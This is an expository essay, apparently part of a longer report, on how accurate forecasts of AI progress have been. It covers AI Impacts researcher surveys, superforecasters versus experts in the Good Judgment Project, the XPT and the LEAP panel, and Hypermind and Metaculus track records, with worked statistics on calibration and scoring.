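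Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, averaged the curves differently, by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve, and got 2058 instead of 2061 from the 2016 answers. They also warn that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, although some respondents may think that HLMI will never happen.

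The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities makes a larger difference. In the 2023 round, people who received fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers of people who received fixed years put the 50% point at 34 years. Both versions ask about the same event, and respondents were assigned to them at random. Grace and colleagues don't know which version produces more accurate forecasts, so they weight them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

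### Milestones that have come due

Grace and colleagues hoped in 2017 that the narrow milestones in their survey would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". Respondents had expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

However, nobody was appointed to judge whether the tasks had been achieved. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the 2023 questionnaire "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved", and respondents who thought a task was already feasible still had to say how many years it would take. The verdicts below were therefore made afterwards, and the last column gives the evidence for each.

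| Milestone | Survey | 50% year | Outcome by October 2026 | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Late | Grace and colleagues still listed it in their 2023 survey as a task that would imply substantial progress in robotics |
| Translate most texts as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time | General use of chatbots for translation by 2024 |
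| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Early (2022–23) | The essays that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 | Open | Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, but on few routes |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's new song | 2023 | 2027 | Open, perhaps early | Convincing imitations exist, but people wrote some of them |
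| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Probably early | Redwood Research's estimate that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in late 2025 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2016 | 2049 | Open | The task is to write a book good enough for the list, which doesn't require a place on it |

The verdict on the essay milestone is less certain than it appears, because the full wording also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016, these detectors searched for copied passages, and a newly generated essay passes that test easily. Many schools now use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If that software counts as a plagiarism detector, AI might have met the milestone later or might not have met it yet.

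The wording of the song milestone doesn't specify how much of the work AI has to do. In April 2023, six months before the survey, a song with imitations of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd spread widely online. A person had written it and used AI for the voices. The researchers expected AI to take about four more years to reach the milestone, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), but someone who cares only about what listeners hear might say it had already done so.

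It is also hard to verify that a task is not yet feasible. Under the 2023 questionnaire's definition, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. The absence of a laundry robot from the shops could therefore mean either that the task was infeasible or that no laboratory tried to build one, and the definition provides no way to tell which.

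With those reservations, researchers were too cautious about writing and too optimistic about robot dexterity in this small set of milestones. Counting the early and late rows would make them look more cautious than they were, because a milestone predicted for 2049 can't yet be late. A fairer test would compare the average probability that respondents' curves gave to each of the 32 milestones being reached by 2026 with the share reached by then.

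Even that test would be weak. Respondents gave each of the 20 milestones at least an even chance of arriving within the decade, so if they were well calibrated, the expected number of arrivals would be between 10 and 20, depending on how far above 50% the probabilities were. The milestones also tend to arrive together. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 20 milestones would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

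Researchers in later surveys disagreed with some of the original forecasts well before the forecast dates arrived. The clearest case is the forecast of when AI could write a bestseller. The 50% date was 2049 in the 2016 paper, 2034 in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and about 2030 in the 2023 survey. (Zhang and colleagues give the first date as 2059, possibly because they averaged the forecasts differently.) The researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore thought the 2016 date was about twenty years too late, but their own date is also a forecast that hasn't been checked against an outcome.

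### Dates that contradict each other

Some problems with the surveys can be seen before any outcome is known. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it is hard to see which occupations would be left to automate after it arrives. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds and 56 years in the fourth. Different people answered the two questions, but the organisers assigned them at random, so the gap arose between groups with much the same opinions.

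In the blog post *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether researchers really expect people to have AI that outperforms them at everything and "effectively sit on that for several generations". Such a delay would make sense if the survey's second question were about adoption, but it covers only feasibility.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but suggest several possible explanations. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the question about full automation, they consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one that they expect to be among the last automated, which may make them think of obstacles. They may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or answer about adoption despite the instruction not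 to.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues gives some support to the last explanation. It misreads the survey question, describing full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If fact-checking at a research organisation can miss this mistake, a respondent hurrying through a questionnaire could easily make it too.

The answers about single occupations are also inconsistent. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, but put the automation of AI research 109 years away. The figures were 74 and 124 years for those who had studied in North America. These answers conflict because HLMI requires machines to surpass people at every task, including AI research. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, which includes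 their own jobs. They may know better than outsiders how hard the work is, or they may find it easier to imagine a machine replacing someone else.

Contradictions like these show that changing the wording of a question can move a forecast from these surveys by several decades. They don't show which date is wrong. The 2116 date for full automation could be decades too late, or the 2047 date for HLMI could equally well be decades too early. Anyone who quotes only one of these dates is leaving out a very different answer to nearly the same question.

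### Thirteen years in fourteen months

From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date for HLMI barely changed. In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran fourteen months later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was thirteen years earlier. The change seems real, because even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents, who were asked how likely HLMI was by fixed years, gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined group of 2022 (37 years). AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but found no notable effect on opinions.

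The forecasts for narrow tasks changed much less than the forecast for HLMI, machines that can do everything, which moved earlier by more than a decade. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. One possible reason for the difference is that a distant date has more room to move. Another is that the HLMI answer depends more on a general impression of how fast the field is progressing, and that impression had just changed dramatically.

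The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey round so far. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years passed. Judged by the 2024 forecast, the 2016 forecast was about two decades too late. Forecasters should revise their forecasts after surprising news, but a well-calibrated group shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision. Three revisions are too few to show that the direction was predictable, especially as the same run of language models may have driven all three, and a later round could reverse them.

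These comparisons are between different groups of people, except that Zhang and colleagues also wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. For these 49 people, the 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift isn't statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction from the sharp move towards earlier dates that came a few years later.

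Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new people, using an easier definition of human-level machine intelligence: machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The new respondents said 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 answers under the same method, although an easier target should have an earlier date. Either researchers had become a little more pessimistic, as the 49 had, or they paid little attention to how demanding the definition was. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to tell which, and this is a good argument for AI Impacts' policy of keeping its questions almost identical between rounds.

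### What averaging can repair

Grace and colleagues, who organised the surveys, describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical influences on progress. Their 2017 paper cites Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

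Her reply to people who would therefore ignore them is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. The 2017 paper adds that many technologies have progressed regularly over long periods, which experts could use in their forecasts, and that the average of many people's forecasts can be much more accurate than a random individual's.

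Averaging forecasts reduces error when people make different mistakes. Suppose each researcher's date for HLMI is typically wrong by 20 years. If the errors of 2,778 researchers are independent, the average will typically be wrong by less than half a year. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.3, because everyone reads the same papers and uses the same chatbots, the average will typically be wrong by about 11 years, and inviting another 20,000 people would barely reduce that. The large sample in 2023 made the organisers surer of what researchers think on average but, as they point out, it did not mean that the researchers agreed more with one another.

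Grace's argument is strongest as a reason to take a possibility seriously. If thousands of researchers think there is a real chance of HLMI within twenty years, a minister can't dismiss it as something no specialist believes. The argument is much weaker as support for 2042 over 2055, because the answers change so much with the wording of the question.

Respondents also have little reason to work hard on any single estimate. AI Impacts pays them for finishing, regardless of accuracy, and the questionnaire takes about fifteen minutes. In 2023, each person estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks and answered questions on risk, policy and the causes of progress. Researching just one task, such as how well robots currently fold clothes, could take a careful forecaster the full fifteen minutes.

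The design also rules out giving more weight to the researchers with the best records. Each person is asked about only four tasks, far too few to tell skill from luck, and the only published comparison of the same respondents' answers in different rounds is Zhang and colleagues', which covers 49 people. In 2016, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date that someone gave for HLMI, so an outsider can't tell whether the most accomplished researchers expect it earlier or later than others do. Recurring panels such as LEAP, which began in 2025, are better suited to building individual records.

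## Tournaments between experts, superforecasters and simple rules

A survey such as AI Impacts' questions thousands of researchers for about fifteen minutes each. Tournament organisers recruit far fewer people, but they ask each person dozens of questions with deadlines and score everyone on the same ones. With enough resolved questions, they can test whether subject experts predict better than skilled forecasters without that expertise, and whether either group beats a simple rule that requires no judgement.

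### Tetlock's political experts

Experts became the usual opponent in these contests largely because of Tetlock's study of political experts. From the 1980s he collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay in its recent range. Tetlock compared the experts' estimates with simple statistical rules and with an uninformed guess of one third for each answer.

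Tetlock found that regional specialists predicted events in their own region little better than chance, and no better than people he called "dilettantes", according to *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), which Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb wrote for the American think tank IFP. Statistical models did better than the human forecasters. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who drew on many theories and sources, consistently beat "hedgehogs", who applied one theory to everything.

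The "dilettantes" in Tetlock's study were people with doctorates forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix, and many readers took it to mean clever amateurs. Leech remembered the book that way too, until he checked. Undergraduates did far worse than either the dilettantes or the specialists, so the study suggests that a great deal of education helps but that specialising further adds little. The equivalent claim about AI would be that robotics researchers can predict the progress of language models about as well as language-model researchers can, which is much less surprising than the claim that anyone can.

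### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then looked for people who were good at forecasting. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, entered with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next season.

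AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2% of forecasters. If the rankings were all luck, each would have had only a 2% chance of finishing there again. Their teams may explain part of this, since an average forecaster surrounded by excellent ones would probably improve too. The best forecasters also scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded, and spent longer deliberating and updating their forecasts. A model that combines such traits and working conditions has a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

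Superforecasters were much more accurate than the other volunteers. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. For pooled forecasts, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a difference of about a quarter.

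The project also got more accurate forecasts from the same people by changing how it pooled their answers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the team, having identified the superforecasters, could give their judgements extra weight in the combined forecast. Contests between groups are therefore hard to interpret, because the winning group may simply have had a better formula for combining its members' answers.

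### "Thirty per cent better than the CIA"

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that, according to leaked results from the IARPA tournament, the best amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. Many later accounts of superforecasting repeat the figure. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech, Yagudin and Arb (2022) reviewed the studies they could find and traced the usual justification for it to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That paper, which also measured something different, can't be the original source because its data run to May 2014.

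The analysts made their forecasts in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. The Good Judgment Project also ran a market, but it got its best score from a formula that averaged volunteers' latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. For example, an average of 70% might become 84%. This adjustment helps when people hold different pieces of the evidence, because each person is then more cautious than the whole group needs to be.

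| Good Judgment Project forecast | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best formula | Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23, or 35% lower |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, but not statistically significant |
| Plain average of forecasters | Clearly worse |

Most of the advantage disappeared when both sides used a market. Leech and Yagudin think applying the better formula to the analysts' forecasts would have closed much of the 35% gap, but nobody has tested this. Payment may also have mattered, since the volunteers received gift cards for taking part.

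The review had to correct its account of the best-known evidence that superforecasters beat experts. Its first version said, as a 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues had, that superforecasters outperformed the analysts. A reader, Tim Oliver, objected that the winning pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin defended the claim at first, then asked the firm Good Judgment, which confirmed that the study had no pool made up of superforecasters alone. Another reader, Christian Ruhl, pointed out that the analysts could choose their questions, so few of them may have been answering in their own field. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

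Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using them together with experts. The first point is fair, but it also means there was little evidence for the popular claim.

A better comparison comes from a project run by the forecasting company Hypermind, which put 217 questions about infectious diseases to experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. Experienced forecasters beat the expert average by 3%, according to IFP, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered to forecast, so ordinary ones might have done worse. Results outside formal studies are also mixed. Users of the platform Metaculus beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths, but they didn't give a Russian invasion of Ukraine more than a 50% chance until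 mid-February 2022, although American intelligence had been warning of one since early December.

In 2022 Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but much less sure that they beat experts. For a complex field like machine learning, they put a 40% probability on expertise possibly bringing significant returns, and on it perhaps being better to look for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than for generalists.

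### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tested this on AI from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran it with superforecasters and with specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other sources of catastrophic risk. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers wanted the same people to make forecasts for the near future, for 2030 and for later decades, so that researchers could eventually see whether forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones.

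The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the split as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in one post, and as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in another. One of these must be a mistake, but the groups were similar in size either way. The institute now counts 172 questions, whereas *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions 59, probably because it counts a question asked about several dates only once.

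Participants first answered alone, then discussed their answers online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030, and rewards for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, so the two sets of forecasts remained distinct enough to compare.

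One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the participant had forgotten some of the details. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts had suitable publications or work histories, but they were also willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks online, so other specialists might have forecast quite differently.

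### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

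| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

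The probability given to a benchmark score depends on how wide a range of scores counts as a match, so 21.4% on MATH might be a poor forecast or a respectable one. Comparing experts with superforecasters is safer, because the same range applied to both. The Olympiad question is easier to score, since AI either reached the gold standard by then or didn't. The experts' 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly (2.5 against 3.8).

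The experts gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes. To see how strongly this favours them, treat the outcomes as independent and multiply. The experts' four probabilities come to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, so the ratio between them is

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The result is 65 with the exact ratios and slightly higher with the rounded ones.) Someone who was undecided about which group understood AI progress better, and who trusted this calculation, would become more than 98% sure that the experts did.

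But the outcomes were far from independent, because better language models produced all four. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.6 independent questions. Raising the 65 to the power of 1.6/4 roughly allows for this.

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number of questions | Odds in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
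| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 to 1 |

At 5 to 1, the undecided person would be a little over 80% sure. Nobody has measured the correlation, though values near the bottom of the table seem more plausible than zero. This calculation leaves out the other indicators of AI progress among the 38 questions. The results are decent evidence that the experts had the better view of AI in 2022, but they come from roughly one big surprise.

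### A tie, and two rules that nobody beat

The experts' advantage disappeared across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts in this comparison answered questions in their own field.

Forecasts about climate technology help to explain the tie. Both groups were much too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

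The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did both in AI, where progress was fast, and in climate technology, where it was slow. The AI specialists may have known something about language models that the superforecasters didn't. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and AI happened to advance quickly. Three benchmarks, a medal and two climate results are too few to show which explanation is right. A fair test would need many technologies, including some that advance quickly and some that stall.

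Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who answered the same questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a normal distribution, that is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. So knowledge, practice or perhaps just effort made a large difference.

The individual forecasters, however, did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly. Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem, but these forecasters gave probabilities and still couldn't beat the rules.

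Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. The medians did not beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule. Leech and Yagudin's 95% confidence that good forecasters beat simple models now looks too high, at least for questions like these that resolve within three years.

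The no-change rule cannot predict a benchmark record or a first gold medal, so it must have failed on the questions where AI surprised people, and its good average must come from the rest. Those few questions matter more than the average to someone who needs to know whether anything dramatic is about to happen in AI. A tournament score that counts every question equally hides these failures, so a good score doesn't justify a government using the rule in place of AI advisers.

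The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Around twenty independent questions like this would all have to resolve "no" to cancel a 5 to 1 lead for the experts. Forecasters who expect little to happen gain credit slowly and can lose it on a single question, so a short record can easily make them look better or worse than they are.

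### A panel that forecasts AI every month

In 2025 the institute set up LEAP, a panel in which it surveys the same people repeatedly, only about AI. The white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that quantify what experts, superforecasters and the general public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

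So a LEAP "expert" is often an authority on labour markets or regulation rather than on training models. That suits a panel that also answers questions about hiring, company valuations and data centres, but on technical questions the expert median partly reflects the opinions of informed non-specialists.

LEAP can also build a track record for each forecaster, which AI Impacts' surveys lack. By the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first wave and the eighth. But the outcomes of LEAP's questions will tend to be correlated, as the XPT's were, so even a long, accurate record may reflect only one correct judgement.

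Some LEAP questions are difficult to score. The panel's AGI question asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. A panel vote would settle disputes over the definition of AGI, but the voters are also the forecasters. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. Each answer is a predicted share of the panel, and doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. Predicting that 30% will choose "slow" is therefore different from giving slow progress a 30% chance, just as predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of victory. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, and changed the wording after readers objected.

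### LEAP's first results

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming competition problems, and its "Hard" section contains those that very few people can solve. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score any AI model would achieve on that section in later years. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This matched the median forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early. Because the question is about the highest score, the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

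A reader's comment on the post makes the result look less dramatic. The Hard section of that problem set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the best four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems had already solved.

With 15 problems, each one is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounts to about two correct answers. If a model solves five of the 15, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from about 15% to 58%. Luck also tends to raise the result, because every new model and every new set of problems is another chance for an unusually high score, and only the highest counts. A careful forecaster should have allowed for that, so the median was still too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% is weaker evidence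 about AI progress than it appears. The no-change rule would have done even worse, forecasting about 7%.

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. A model with a horizon of three hours succeeds on about four in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

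LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

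That is about 3.1 hours, so the horizon had passed the public's forecast and was some 20 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts aren't wrong yet, and they won't be if progress pauses. Their medians implied that the horizon would double roughly every seven months from the survey's launch. It doubled in under three weeks, although one new model can produce a jump that a smooth trend wouldn't. People who answered in the last few days could also have seen the new figure before making their forecasts.

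Superforecasters no longer look like the cautious group. In the same wave, they gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts put that date at 2030 and the public at 2037. Since the summer of 2025, they had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They may have learned from the XPT results, which came out in between, or reacted more strongly to the same news. Either way, the two groups' 2022 forecasts are an uncertain guide to which group will be more accurate now.

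In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Heads of AI companies were almost the only ones to overestimate progress, and only by a little. Todd suggests that when these executives promised something in six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18. Amodei's six-month forecast about code fits that range, since Redwood Research guessed that it would come true at Anthropic after nine to fifteen months.

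Unlike the XPT and LEAP, Todd's comparison did not have everyone answer the same questions in advance. Company heads make so many public statements that the result depends heavily on which ones are scored. The comparison also covers only one 18-month period of unusually fast progress, in which the most optimistic forecasters were bound to do well. If progress had stalled, the same executives would have come last, even if they had reasoned just as well.

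## Yearly contests and open platforms on AI progress

The organisers of the XPT and LEAP chose who took part. Other organisers have opened their questions to almost anyone, in contests with a closing date or on public websites, and have mostly asked about the next one to four years. Several rounds have now resolved, so the mistakes people made in 2021 can be compared with those they made in 2025.

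### The MATH surprise of 2022

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, where experienced forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU, which the XPT also used. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests how well AI recognises what happens in videos, and the robust version of CIFAR-10, which tests how well it classifies pictures altered to fool it.

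| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the 90% ranges had been well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside their ranges about 5% of the time. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted". The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the paid forecasters expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The first year's result beat their forecast for 2024 and nearly reached their forecast for 2025. Steinhardt had found even the 52% startlingly high in 2021, so his own forecast would have been less accurate than theirs.

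The 50.3% came from a paper published on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If the paper had come out a day later, the record would have stood at about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Asking when the record would pass 50% would have been more robust, because a one-day delay would have changed the answer by only one day.

The contest's design may explain some of the forecasters' error. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good general forecasting record, thought the limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500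 to forecast MATH in 2026 with no limit on the range. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then, and it reached that level four years early.

In the second year, the records rose to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters could revise their forecasts until mid-August 2022, after seeing how inaccurate their first-year forecasts had been. Their range for MATH contained the result, but they missed MMLU by a wide margin again. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022. By then, Steinhardt had already worked out that combining the methods of two existing models should give about 74%.

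Steinhardt published his own forecasts that July. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. He had also written down his reasons, which let him check whether he had been lucky. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that companies would train their larger models on more data.

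### Four gradings of Metaculus

Metaculus has a longer record of AI forecasts than any single contest. Four evaluations of that record between 2021 and 2023 reached different conclusions about how good its forecasters are, and even about whether they expect too much progress or too little.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected. Yet the median forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. A Brier score can match expectations even when the forecasts lean one way. For example, someone who says 50% to everything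 expects a score of 0.25 and gets it even if nothing happens.

If the questions had been independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of so few developments. They weren't independent, so Dillon considered this only weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. His 16 numerical questions gave clearer evidence that the crowd was far too sure of its forecasts. Eight results were on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, but only two fell within the crowd's middle 50% range, which should have held about eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about one time in 500. Forecasters were overconfident partly because they overlooked causes outside AI research. For example, one forecast about computing went badly wrong when bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips.

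*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, an outside analysis from March 2023, found that the crowd's median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, which it described as close to random, compared with 0.126 on all topics. Two months later, Metaculus objected that the analysis covered only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the crowd's median scored 0.207. The "Metaculus Prediction", which weights and adjusts forecasts much as the Good Judgment Project's best formula did, scored 0.182.

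Metaculus is right that 0.207 is hard to get by guessing. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than that on questions whose true chance lay between 30% and 70%. But Metaculus compares it with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, which is a lenient baseline. In the outside analysis, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions about AI came out "yes", so giving that figure every time would have scored 0.232. If the share was similar among Metaculus's 64 questions, the crowd's score was about 11% better than this baseline, and the weighted forecast's about 22% better. This baseline is a little too strict, because forecasters could not have known the share in advance.

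The crowd did better on 88 numerical questions. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which turns a forecast into a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the result be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. The weighted forecast scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median. That fits Dillon's finding, because pushing a forecast further in the direction it already leans makes it less accurate when the crowd is already too confident.

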